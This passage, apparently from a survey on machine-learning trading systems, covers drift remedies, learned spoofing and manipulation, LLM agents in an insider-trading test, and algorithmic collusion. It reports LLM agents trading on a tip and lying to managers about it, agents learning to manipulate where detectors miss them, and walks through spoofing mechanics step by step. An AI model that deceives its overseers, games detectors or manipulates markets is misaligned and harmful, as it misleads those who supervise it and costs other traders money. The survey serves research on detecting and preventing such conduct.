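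Slower market changes can also make forecasts less accurate. *CAST* (2026) divides 2010 to 2025 into five periods and compares each forecaster's error in later periods with its error in the first. Models fitted to one historical window became less accurate, while two methods that adapt as new prices arrive stayed close to their initial accuracy. However, the errors are percentages of the share price, and a forecaster can keep those small by repeating yesterday's price.

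In crypto futures, where traders often borrow several times their capital, the same mistakes cost more. *FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compressed hundreds of market indicators into a single number and plotted it over time. In late 2022, a cluster of readings near −20 jumped to 20. The paper attributes this to rising US interest rates, though the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX that November seems at least as likely a cause. It also tested 12 existing strategies, most of them using reinforcement learning, on the second half of 2023 with five-fold leverage. On BNB, a coin whose price fell for much of that time, 11 of the 12 lost more than half their money. Two algorithms had identical results on all six measures, presumably because both had learned to buy and hold.

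### Retraining on a moving window

The commonest remedy is to retrain regularly on the most recent data and discard the rest. This assumes that the recent past resembles the near future, and it costs precision, because a shorter window leaves fewer cases to average over. If the true average return drifts by d per day, an estimate from the last n days has an expected squared error of about

σ²/n + (d × n/2)²

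where σ is the standard deviation of daily returns. The first term is noise and the second is staleness. Take the earlier forecast with an edge of 0.02% a day in an asset with σ of 1%, and suppose the edge shrinks by 0.004 percentage points a year. With a one-year window the typical error is 0.063 percentage points, with twenty years it is 0.042, and the best choice, about eight years, gives 0.027. Even the best window leaves an error larger than the edge.

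The right window also depends on the model. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a complex model needs a long window to control its noise, so a simple model with a short window can beat it when markets are unsettled. The paper's procedure compares combinations of model and window in pairs, judges each pair on its own stretch of recent data, and eliminates the worse one. The paper measures accuracy by R², the share of the variation in returns that a forecast explains, here relative to always forecasting zero. On 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016, the procedure reached an R² of 0.049, 14% better than the best fixed window, and raised the monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.30 to 0.33.

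The advantage was clearest in the 1990 recession, when the procedure's R² was 0.027, against 0.009 for the shortest fixed window and negative values for medium and long ones. It only narrowly beat the best long window in 2001 (0.125 against 0.117) and 2008 (0.041 against 0.039). Choosing the window adaptively seems to protect against a bad choice of window with little downside, but a long fixed window would have done nearly as well in two of the three recessions.

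### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A developer can instead keep the model and reduce its positions when conditions look unfamiliar. An alarm that monitors only the model's inputs will react to a jump in volatility, but it can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to returns if the inputs themselves look normal. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves this for a common design in which a second model predicts how wrong the first will be on each stock. If only the relation between inputs and returns changes, no combination of those predictions detects the change better than chance.

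Alarms that monitor forecast errors detect such changes, but they also go off when the market has only become more volatile. The method in *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tracks both kinds of change and reports which has occurred, with no misses or false alarms in 40 runs on artificial data. Market data are much noisier, and errors are known only after the forecast period ends. If a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 suddenly loses its entire edge, it takes about a year for its average return to fall two standard errors below expectations.

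A model that ranks many stocks provides more evidence per day about whether it is working. Sanderink built a gate that allows trading only if the ranking has worked recently, and compared it with one based on the VIX, an index of expected volatility. Given a day when the model worked and a day when it failed, the gate based on recent performance gave the higher score to the working day 72% of the time. The VIX gate did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. At least in this case, market turbulence was a poor guide to whether the model was working. The better gate was right on 80% of the days when it allowed trading, but it kept the strategy out of the market 47% of the time. Sanderink gives two conflicting sets of Sharpe ratios for the gated strategy, so the gate's effect on profit is unclear.

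### Ensembles of specialists

An ensemble keeps several models and uses whichever suits the conditions. *FineFT* combines one with a detector:

1. It trains a group of Q-learning networks. For each past trade, it mainly updates the network whose estimate was already closest, so that the networks come to specialise.
2. It tests every network on market types such as rising, falling and sideways, and keeps the best one for each. For each type it also trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the market indicators and tries to reconstruct them. A poor reconstruction means that the conditions are unfamiliar.
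3. In use, it picks the specialist whose autoencoder best recognises the recent market. If none recognises it well enough, a cautious rule takes over that opens no new positions and closes the current one if the trade has lost more than 5%.

The table compares its returns over the six test months with those of three of the competitors. EDQN is a plain ensemble, MHFT uses specialists but has no check for unfamiliar conditions, and RAQR is a learner designed to avoid the worst outcomes.

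| | BNB | Bitcoin | Polkadot | Ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineFT | 84% | 77% | 18% | 39% |
| MHFT | −50% | −26% | 220% | −75% |
| EDQN | −65% | 25% | −66% | −46% |
| RAQR | −69% | 3% | −4% | −6% |

*FineFT* was the only one of the 13 systems to make money in all four markets, and its largest fall from a peak was 24%. Its caution reduced its profit on Polkadot, where MHFT made twelve times as much. The cautious rule controlled trading for most of the Bitcoin test, and increasingly so as the test moved further from the training data, so the system needs regular retraining to keep trading at all. The late-2022 jump falls within the training year, so the results don't show how any of these systems would have handled it. An ensemble also relies on the future resembling one of the conditions its members were trained on. If the relation between inputs and returns changes, the autoencoders may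 still recognise the market and select a specialist trained on the old relation.

### Preparing for the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust optimisation builds caution into the training itself. The developer picks a set of distributions around the training data and looks for the policy π that does best under the worst of them:

maximise over π: min over Q with d(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[profit of π]

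P is the distribution of the training data, Q is any alternative distribution, d measures the distance between the two, and the radius ρ is the maximum distance allowed.

Take an asset that gains 2% in a calm month and loses 6% in a crisis month. In the training data 10% of months were crises, so a $100,000 position earned $1,200 a month on average. Let x be the position in units of $100,000, and let price impact cost $600 × x². The ordinary solution maximises 1,200x − 600x², which gives x = 1. Now measure distance by the change in the share of crisis months. With a radius of 10 points, the worst case for a buyer is 20% crises, the average gain falls to $400 per unit and the best position is one third. With a radius of 20 points, the worst case is 30% crises and a loss of $400 per unit, so the best position is zero. Average monthly profits are then:

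| Policy | Position | 10% crises | 20% crises | 30% crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $100,000 | $600 | −$200 | −$1,000 |
| Robust, radius of 10 points | $33,333 | $333 | $67 | −$200 |
| Robust, radius of 20 points | none | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The moderately robust policy gives up $267 a month if nothing changes and still makes money if crises become twice as common. The very robust policy never trades. Selling short doesn't help it, because a short seller's worst case is a market with fewer crises, where the asset gains value. A robust policy takes a position only if the average return has the same sign under every distribution in its set.

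Trading signals are so weak that this condition soon fails. With ten years of daily data, the estimated edge of 0.02% has a standard error of 0.02%, so a set that covers two standard errors either way runs from −0.02% to 0.06%. Because the set contains zero, the model stays out of the market even before the developer allows for change. Sanderink cites a similar result from portfolio theory, a 2007 paper by Garlappi and colleagues in which portfolios become safer as uncertainty about the parameters grows.

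RAQR's results are one example of this. RAQR gives extra weight to bad outcomes, which amounts to assuming a more pessimistic distribution, so it is closely related to methods that guard against a set of distributions. On Polkadot and Ether, its returns varied between a thirtieth and a sixtieth as much as EDQN's, so it must have traded very little, yet it still lost 4% and 6% respectively. The same design lost 69% on BNB.

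Milder approaches to robustness have worked better. *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (2026) describes choosing model settings that work across several different market periods, so there is no need to detect the current one. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* compares robust settings for a market-making program with greedy ones, which make no allowance for change. The robust settings did better on later data for every stock and period tested, and the gap was wider in 2020. The gap was smallest for the food company McCormick, whose stock was so quiet and thinly traded that no setting could do much better than another.

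## When the profit objective leads to manipulation and concealment

A trading system can cause harm even when the market resembles its training data and its forecasts are correct. If profit is its only objective and misleading other traders is profitable, training favours behaviour that misleads them, whether or not the developer considered it. The best-studied example is spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to mislead others about supply or demand. Human traders also spoof. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a record settlement of $920 million.

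### How a misleading order earns a reward

Suppose a program holds 1,000 of the $10 shares from the earlier examples and is trying to sell them. The highest offer to buy is $9.99.

1. The program places orders to buy 5,000 shares at $9.97 and $9.98, just below the best offer, where nobody is likely to sell to it.
2. Other programs compare the buy orders in the book with the sell orders, infer that demand is strong and buy 4,000 shares. With λ at 0.00001, the price rises by 4 cents.
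3. The program sells its 1,000 shares at $10.03 and cancels its buy orders.

It earns $40 more than it would have from an honest sale. The traders who bought at the higher prices lose money when the price falls back.

A Q-learning program can find this sequence by trial and error because its update rule passes value back from later states to earlier actions. Suppose placing the buy orders costs $1 in fees and leads to a state where selling earns an extra $40. With a learning rate of α = 0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the target value for placing the orders is −1 + 0.9 × 40 = 35. One update raises the table entry from 0 to 3.5, and repeated updates bring it close to 35. The table does not distinguish misleading orders from other actions that tend to precede a good sale.

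The scheme depends on how other traders react. If they ignored unfilled orders, the program would only lose the fees it paid. If a large seller arrived before the program cancelled its orders, the program would own 5,000 more shares in a falling market.

Manipulation can also work through real trades. If price impact is proportional to order size, a trader who buys and then sells the same amount breaks even before costs. But impact tends to grow more slowly than order size. Suppose an order for 1,000 shares moves the price by 1 cent and an order for 10,000 moves it by only 3.2 cents, as it would if impact grew with the square root of size. A program that buys 1,000 shares ten times raises the price by 10 cents and pays an average of about 5 cents above the starting price. It then sells all 10,000 at once, which lowers the price by 3.2 cents, so it receives an average of about 8.4 cents above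 the starting price. The program gains $340, minus $200 for the two-cent gap between buying and selling prices. The remaining $140 shrinks or disappears if the impact of the early purchases fades before the sale.

### Simulated agents that discovered manipulation

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020), a learning program started with no strategy. It followed a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. It traded against 900 simulated traders who based their forecasts on fundamental value, past returns and noise. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates, recombines them and adds random changes, tried 10,000 lists in each of 1,500 generations. With the winning list, the program bought heavily at first. The price rose, and traders who extrapolated past returns kept it rising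 after the program slowed its buying. The program then sold at the higher prices.

Mizuta also ran the search with prices that did not respond to the program's trades, as in a backtest. The best list then mostly bought, because the price was below fundamental value, and no manipulation appeared. Training only on past prices therefore gives a developer some protection, since those prices don't show the program's own effect on the market. A reinforcement learner trained in a simulator that models other traders' responses lacks that protection. A firm may also lose it by retraining on live data that include its own trades.

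The result shows that such a discovery is possible, but not how likely it is. Every simulation used the same random numbers, so the algorithm could replay one market history millions of times, and Mizuta ran the full search only once.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studied a market in which price impact flattens out. The agent saw only the time, the price and its holdings, and had to finish each 21-step episode with no holdings. After 500 training episodes, it bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last. In 1,000 test simulations, this strategy made a small but statistically significant profit at low and intermediate volatility. A rival method, which knew the form of the price model but had to estimate its parameters from 500 simulated orders, lost money on average.

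There are two reasons for caution. Only the highest of the three volatility levels was taken from a real share (Microsoft in April 2018), and at that level the agent's profit was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reward formula also credits the agent immediately for each purchase, and Tsaknaki and colleagues link the direction of its trading to that formula. The agent may have learned to buy because each purchase brought an immediate reward, without learning that the whole sequence was profitable.

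Spoofing requires a program to place and cancel orders as well as trade. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presented an early model with built-in manipulative strategies and used reinforcement learning to analyse what encourages traders to use them. Byrd instead gave a Q-learning agent only ordinary actions: buy at once, place a buy order slightly below the current price, cancel, sell or do nothing. The reward was trading profit minus a small fee per message. The simulated market had 1,000 simple traders and ten high-frequency programs that predicted prices from the balance of buy and sell orders in the book.

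An agent that could neither leave orders waiting nor cancel them earned an average of $405 a day. With all actions available, the agent earned an average of $61,764 a day, mainly at the expense of the ten order-book programs. Byrd's detector, trained on a scripted spoofer, gave this agent's behaviour an average score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.842 for a policy written to spoof.

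The agent also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when other traders filled its misleading orders. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) models a market maker whose learning algorithm spoofs more often the more inventory risk the market maker tolerates. The risk of having misleading orders filled may explain this result. A firm could therefore make spoofing more likely by loosening a risk setting that isn't meant to control conduct.

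All of this evidence comes from simulations. In Byrd's market, the order-book programs keep following the same rule no matter how much money they lose. Real traders would probably pay less attention to unfilled orders after losing money by relying on them, which would make spoofing less profitable.

### Penalties and imperfect detectors

A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a detector recognises manipulation. Suppose a program can either sell honestly for a profit of $100 or manipulate the price for a profit of $300. If the detector catches manipulation with probability p and the penalty is F, the expected reward from manipulating is

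300 − p × F

Honest selling is better only if the expected penalty, p × F, is more than $200. If p is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $2,000. With a penalty of $1,000, manipulation still earns $200 on average, twice as much as honesty. In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) model the same trade-off for an investor who risks a fine from the authorities, and find that the investor spoofs less as the fine increases.

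Detection rates also vary between situations. Say half the program's sales take place in quiet markets, where the detector catches 90% of manipulation, and half in busy markets, where it catches 5%. The average rate is 47.5%, so a penalty of $1,000 seems more than enough, with an expected reward of −$175. But a Q-learning program keeps a separate value for each state:

| Market | Detection rate | Honest sale | Manipulation | What the program learns |
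|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 90% | $100 | −$600 | Sell honestly |
| Busy | 5% | $100 | $250 | Manipulate |

Without the penalty, the program would manipulate every sale and set off the alarm on 47.5% of them. With it, the program manipulates half of its sales and sets off the alarm on 2.5% of all sales. Alarms fall by 95% but manipulation falls by only half, so a developer who counted only alarms would think the problem was nearly solved.

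Something similar may have happened when Byrd used the detector to train the agent not to spoof. One version, called reward shaping, multiplies the profit from each sale by one minus the detector's score. The other, called action reranking, uses the same factor to reduce the estimated value of each suspicious action before the agent chooses.

| Version of the agent | Detector score | Agent's daily profit | Order-book programs' daily result |
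|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting orders or cancellations | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| All actions, profit only | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| All actions, reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| All actions, action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the two guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof. They did less damage, but they still earned about 50 times as much as the restricted agent, and the order-book programs lost nearly 50 times as much to them. The guided agents may have found honest ways to profit that were unavailable to the restricted agent with its few actions, but a milder form of spoofing that the detector scores low would produce the same pattern.

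Reward shaping would favour such a form. At a score of 0.755, the original spoofing keeps about a quarter of its profit, or roughly $15,000 a day. The behaviour that replaced it keeps about $18,500, and the restricted agent's strategy is worth only $405. Even a score of 1 only reduces the profit to zero, so the method never makes spoofing worse than doing nothing. Byrd acknowledges that the study equates spoofing with a high detector score and that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises.

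In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he describes as a thought experiment, Hall (2024) recommends testing whether a trading network values compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught". In the two-action example, a test run only in quiet markets would find no manipulation. The developer would have to test the program where manipulation is unlikely to be detected, and check the results by some means other than the detector used in training.

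### Constraints and monitoring

A hard constraint removes an action altogether, so the agent cannot take it however large the profit. Byrd's restricted agent could not spoof, and its detector score was zero. However, the same constraint would rule out market making, which depends on leaving orders waiting and cancelling them. It also would not have prevented the schemes studied by Mizuta and by Tsaknaki and colleagues, because those schemes involved only buying and selling.

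A developer can use narrower constraints, such as forbidding a program to place large buy orders while it is selling. The developer then has to set a size limit, and a learning program will tend to settle just inside it if profit is highest there. Constraining the estimated probability of manipulation avoids the need to choose a number of shares, but relies on the same detector that a penalty would.

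Firms and exchanges can also monitor orders after a program has sent them. Public market data do not show who placed an order, so only the exchange, a broker or a regulator can follow one trader's sequence of actions. Even they may find spoofing hard to spot, because a spoofer's orders are hidden among very many updates to the order book, as *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) points out.

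On more than 500,000 test sequences of 20 actions, Byrd's detector raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing. About 3% of those sequences were spoofing. If only one in 100,000 were, the same error rates would give about seven false alarms for every real case. The detector also had to recognise only one scripted spoofing strategy. Byrd cites a 2020 study by Wang and Wellman in which a simulated spoofer, trained against a detector, learned to make its activity look like market making.

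In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) rely less on known cases of manipulation. They train a network on data from cryptocurrency exchanges to predict price movements from the size of new orders and their distance from the best price. An exchange could use these predictions to find orders capable of misleading other traders. It would still need to see what the trader did next, because an honest investor's large order can also move the price.

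### Language models with an inside tip

An LLM trading agent's behaviour reflects both the goal in its prompt and what the model learned from human writing about traders. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn tested GPT-4 in a simulated job as an investment manager. The company was doing badly and management wanted better results. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip even though management disapproved of insider trading. When it reported the trade to its manager, it hid the real reason, although no prompt had told it to lie.

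*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports that GPT-4's likelihood of making the trade depended substantially on whether the prompt emphasised profit or strongly discouraged such behaviour.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families in the same scenario. They combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model. Another language model judged the results. Single agents made the insider trade in 35.4% of all runs. In 31.0% of all runs, they made the trade, misreported the reason and kept up the deception when the manager asked directly. This means they did so in nearly nine in ten of the runs with an insider trade. When three agents shared the job, the figures were 68.2% and 62.2%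 of all runs.

Instructions to behave ethically were less effective here than the GPT-4 results might suggest. Under what Onyame and colleagues call existential pressure, teams given these instructions still had a persistent-deception rate of 80%. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 worked alone. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to how the leading commercial models of late 2026 would behave.

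Shkolnikov questions whether such experiments show deception by the model, because LLMs are non-deterministic and can give a false answer even when they assign the true answer a higher probability. Shkolnikov therefore took two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured their preference between admitting and denying the tip before they answered. They preferred concealment more when the manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively.

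Instructions to maximise returns strengthened the preference for concealment by 12 points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen when hiding the tip protected the gains, which fits a financial motive. But they also strengthened it by 3 and 4 points, respectively, when hiding the tip forfeited the gains. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had understood the payoffs fell below the required standard. Still, it suggests that the instruction may work partly by prompting the models to act like a certain kind of trader. An LLM may conceal a trade even when this costs money, unlike a Q-learning program, which misleads others only as far as doing so has raised its reward in training.

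Onyame and colleagues interpret their results as strategic deception. Shkolnikov argues that the prompt supplies the role and the goal, so the behaviour cannot show that a deceptive objective originated in the model. The false report misleads the manager either way, but the disagreement affects the choice of remedy. If the role triggers the behaviour, removing the financial gain from concealment will not be enough to prevent it.

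Training for honesty had a large effect. Onyame and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general examples of honest disclosure, none involving insider trading, and persistent deception by teams fell from 62% to 30% of runs. They then had each model generate its own answers and trained it to match the probabilities that a smaller, honesty-trained model assigned to the words in them. This reduced the 80% rate to 3%. The improvement carried over to a scenario that was not in the training data, but the test was still a fixed text simulation with no real market or money.

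### Manipulation law and intent

US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Intent separates a spoofer from a market maker who places the same order and cancels it because the price has moved. This test is hard to apply when the developer wanted only profit and the program cancels an order because one table entry is higher than another. Byrd points out that CFTC guidance excludes reckless trading from the spoofing offence, so spoofing that a program learned by accident may not be a violation. Mizuta cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Gregory Scopino that a person who builds a trading program without intending manipulation may escape liability when the program manipulates the market.

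The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply or demand, unless the trader shows a legitimate reason and follows accepted market practice. Even under a rule that requires intent, a firm would probably find it harder to claim ignorance if it saw repeated alarms and left the program running.

An LLM agent may leave written reasoning that looks like proof of intent. In one run by Onyame and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B wrote privately that it needed a deceptive response and then denied knowing about the merger. Courts would have to treat such text carefully, especially explanations that a model gives after it acts. Shkolnikov asked models to choose one of ten options secretly and later to reveal it. The models had made no choice before they were asked to reveal it, yet they gave answers spread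 across all ten options. When the prompt had specified the secret choice, they almost always reported it correctly. Reasoning written before an action is better evidence because it becomes part of the input to the model's later decisions, but it does not establish whose intent it expresses.

An alternative is to make people responsible for preventing manipulation, whether or not the program can be said to intend it. Mizuta suggests requiring builders to stop their programs from manipulating markets, and Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require detectors of unwanted behaviour during training. Hall argues that UK regulators' conduct rules already apply to trading managers, who must therefore ensure that their algorithms comply. He adds that a manager who chooses a highly complex model over a simpler one is responsible for any harm that the added complexity causes.

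## How trading algorithms learn to collude

Trading programs can also profit at other people's expense without misleading anyone. If several programs have the same information about a share, each can trade less on it, so that the price moves less and they gain more on every share they trade. Economists call this tacit collusion, which means coordinating, without agreement or communication, to earn more than competition would allow. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which Q-learning programs learn to collude. Depending on how noisy the market is, they do so either by punishing each other or by making the same mistake.

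### What competitors and cartels earn

Suppose two speculators both know that the $10 share from the earlier examples will be worth $10.12 by the end of the day. With λ at 0.00001, every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by a cent. Assume, as Dou and colleagues do, that all orders in a round fill at the same final price. One speculator's profit then depends on both orders:

| | Rival buys 3,000 | Rival buys 4,000 |
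|---|---|---|
| Buy 3,000 shares | $180 | $150 |
| Buy 4,000 shares | $200 | $160 |

Buying 4,000 pays better whatever the rival does, so two competing speculators buy 4,000 each and earn $160. A cartel would have each of them buy 3,000 and earn $180. For any number of speculators I, the two benchmark orders are

competition: x = (v − v̄) / ((I + 1) × λ)

cartel: x = (v − v̄) / (2 × I × λ)

where v is the fundamental value and v̄ is its long-run average, here the starting price of $10. Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits rise from one benchmark toward the other:

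Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If both speculators buy 3,500 shares, each earns $175 and Δ is 0.75. Under the paper's definition, collusion requires high profits, and each speculator must also be able to gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating from the collusive strategy. In the table, a speculator who moves from 3,000 shares to 4,000 earns an extra $20 and costs the rival $30.

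### The simulated market

The simulation repeats this situation millions of times, each time with a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. It extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle and has four kinds of participant:

- Informed speculators know v exactly. The main experiments have two.
- Noise traders place random orders with a standard deviation of σ.
- Price-sensitive investors ignore news. They buy when the price is below v̄ and sell when it is above, in the amount z = −ξ(p − v̄). They stand in for pension funds that hedge and for individuals who trade on price charts.
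- A market maker sees the combined order y from speculators and noise traders but can't tell them apart. It sets the price p that minimises the expected value of (y + z)² + θ(p − v)², where the first term is the cost of holding stock and the second is the cost of mispricing.

A Q-learning program replaces each speculator. It receives the current value, the previous round's value and the previous round's price, and chooses among 15 order sizes. Its learning rate α is 0.01 and its discount factor γ is 0.95. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and continued each one until no program had changed its strategy for a million consecutive rounds.

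### Punishment through the price

Caution makes no sense for a speculator in a single round, but it can over many rounds if the rival reacts. Suppose the rival responds to an order of 4,000 shares by buying 4,000 itself in each of the next two rounds. The speculator who places that order gains $20 now and loses $20 in each of those two rounds. At a discount factor of 0.95, the losses have a present value of about $37, which exceeds the gain.

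The rival can see the price but not the order. An extra 1,000 shares raise the price by a cent, which the rival can easily notice if noise traders normally buy or sell about 100 shares, but not if they buy or sell 20,000. Edward Green and Robert Porter described this kind of arrangement, a price-trigger strategy, in 1984, long before anyone applied it to learning programs. Firms hold back as long as the price stays within a threshold, compete for a while when it crosses the threshold, and then return to holding back.

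Dou and colleagues explain how Q-learners arrive at such a strategy without reasoning about rivals at all:

1. During early exploration, everyone's orders are random. Aggressive orders earn the most against random rivals, so their table entries rise.
2. As exploration fades, all the programs trade aggressively against each other. Profits fall to about the competitive level, and the entries for aggressive orders fall too.
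3. Occasional random moves reveal that cautious orders are worth more in rounds that follow a moderate price response to news. When all the programs become cautious in those rounds, the next price response is moderate as well, and the pattern sustains itself.
4. After a large price response, aggressive orders still have the highest entries. The programs therefore turn aggressive, and this works as a punishment.

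With little noise (σ = 0.1) and many price-sensitive investors (ξ = 500), Δ averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues then tested the trained programs by injecting a single unexpected noise order. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's average order had no effect on later trading. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the programs trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts. The reaction was much weaker one round later and then died away. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for a round, it gained and its rival lost. In the next round both traded aggressively and did worse than usual.

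These reactions closely match the theoretical strategy, but Dou and colleagues chose the theory's three punishment settings to fit the simulation, so some resemblance was guaranteed. In a better test, they removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, and Δ fell to zero. This is good, though not quite conclusive, evidence that collusion depended on using the previous price. Removing it also shrinks each table from 46,500 entries to 1,500, so each entry is updated far more often, and better-trained programs might compete harder anyway.

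### Bad luck and abandoned orders

When noise traders dominate the price, trading programs can no longer infer from it what a rival did. They still collude, because they learn to avoid aggressive orders after some turn out badly by chance.

In this version of the two-speculator example, the rival buys 3,000 shares. One program's entries start at their correct values, $200 for an aggressive order of 4,000 shares and $180 for a cautious order of 3,000. The update leaves out future rewards, and α is 0.1. In an ordinary round, noise traders buy or sell 5,000 shares with equal probability, so the aggressive order earns $0 or $400 and the cautious one earns $30 or $330.

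1. In one unusual round, the program buys 4,000 shares and noise traders happen to buy 30,000. The price rises to $10.37, and the program loses $1,000. The entry for the aggressive order drops from 200 to 200 + 0.1 × (−1,000 − 200) = 80.
2. The cautious order now has the higher entry, so the program switches to it. The entry for the aggressive order stays at 80, because a Q-learner updates only the action it takes. Starting from 180, it would take eleven bad rounds in a row to push the cautious entry below 80.
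3. Had noise traders sold 30,000 shares instead, the program would have earned $1,400, and the entry would have risen to 320. The program would then have kept placing aggressive orders, earning $200 on average, and after 22 rounds the error of $120 would have shrunk to about $12.

Programs correct their overestimates while their underestimates persist. A program can also come to underestimate the cautious order, but the same shock would lower that order's entry by $90 instead of $120, so over time programs are more likely to give up on the aggressive order. Random exploration can correct the underestimate, but in this example it would take about 17 retests, and by then the program rarely explores. Once both programs have given up on large orders, each earns an average of $180 instead of $160.

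Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning bias, or "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of price triggers. With high noise (σ = 100), their programs did not react to price shocks. When they forced one program to trade aggressively, it earned more that round at its rival's expense, then went back to its old order. The rival never retaliated. Changing the discount factor γ also helps tell the mechanisms apart. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.95 increased collusion when noise was low, since the threat of punishment matters only to a program that values future profit, but made little difference when noise was high. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues trace excessive withdrawals from a simulated fund to a similar bias.

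### Profits, prices and market conditions

Algorithms can collude through price triggers only when there are many price-sensitive investors and little noise. When noise is high or there are few such investors, they collude through over-pruning instead. The table gives average profits per round in the model's own units, and the market maker breaks even throughout.

| ξ | σ | What sustains collusion | Each speculator | Price-sensitive investors | Noise traders |
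|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | Price triggers | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 500 | 100 | Over-pruning | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 500 | 250 | Over-pruning | 54.5 | 16 | −125 |
| 5 | 2 | Over-pruning | 0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses would occur without collusion, because informed traders profit from uninformed ones even when they compete. At ξ = 500, the benchmark formulas give a profit of about 49 for a competing speculator and 55 for a cartel member, so collusion adds roughly 5 to each speculator's profit. In this model, a cartel can raise two speculators' profits by at most 12.5%. A cartel of nine could nearly triple its members' profits, but when Dou and colleagues raised the number of speculators from two to nine, Δ fell throughout in the high-noise market and from four speculators upward in the low-noise one.

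At ξ = 500, an average speculator's order is roughly 100 units. Price triggers dominate when σ is below about 3, and over-pruning dominates when it is above about 20. Price triggers therefore require a market in which noise traders' net orders are no more than about 3% of one informed speculator's order. Few real markets are likely to be that quiet, which makes over-pruning the more relevant mechanism if either matters in practice. Collusion is weakest when σ is between the two thresholds. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes it as absent in this range, while the original paper reports above-competitive profits at every noise level.

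Dou and colleagues argue that price triggers fail at low ξ because the market maker then, in theory, concentrates on estimating the asset's true value, so speculators must hide what they know. That explanation fits their general proof better than their simulation, where the pricing formula gives the market maker's estimate of value a weight of only 0.4% at ξ = 5 and θ = 0.1. A simpler explanation is that λ is about a hundred times as high at ξ = 5 as at ξ = 500, so speculators place much smaller orders, which the same amount of noise hides better.

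Collusion also makes prices less accurate, whichever mechanism produces it. In the example with the $10.12 share, competing speculators move the price 8 of the 12 cents toward its true value. At a Δ of 0.75 they move it 7 cents, so the remaining error is 5 cents instead of 4. Dou and colleagues define price informativeness as the variance of the speculators' orders divided by the variance of noise orders. If λ and the noise stay the same, this ratio is 23% lower at a Δ of 0.75 than under competition, and 44% lower in a full cartel. Their measure of liquidity, which is higher when the market maker holds less of a noise trader's order, also falls as collusion increases. These effects are moderate for a market with two speculators, and only the speculators in the model gain from collusion.

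### Bubbles that programs build together

The basic Q-learner reacts to the current state. In a follow-up paper, the same three economists gave the programs a planning module that predicts how today's trades will change tomorrow's conditions. They also added trend followers, who buy after prices rise, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing with limited capital.

Suppose two programs each buy 5,000 shares of a $10 stock in small orders and push the price to $10.10. Trend followers then buy 10,000 shares, and the price reaches $10.20. If the programs sell together, the price drops back to $10.10 and each program makes $500. The trend followers lose $1,000 when they sell later.

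Mizuta's learning program exploited trend followers in a similar way, but it acted alone. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two obstacles when several speculators try this together. First, once the bubble is large, each has a reason to sell before the others. In the example, a program that sells before its partner makes $625 and leaves the partner with $375. Second, if a speculator stops cooperating before a large bubble has formed, the others have little means of punishing it.

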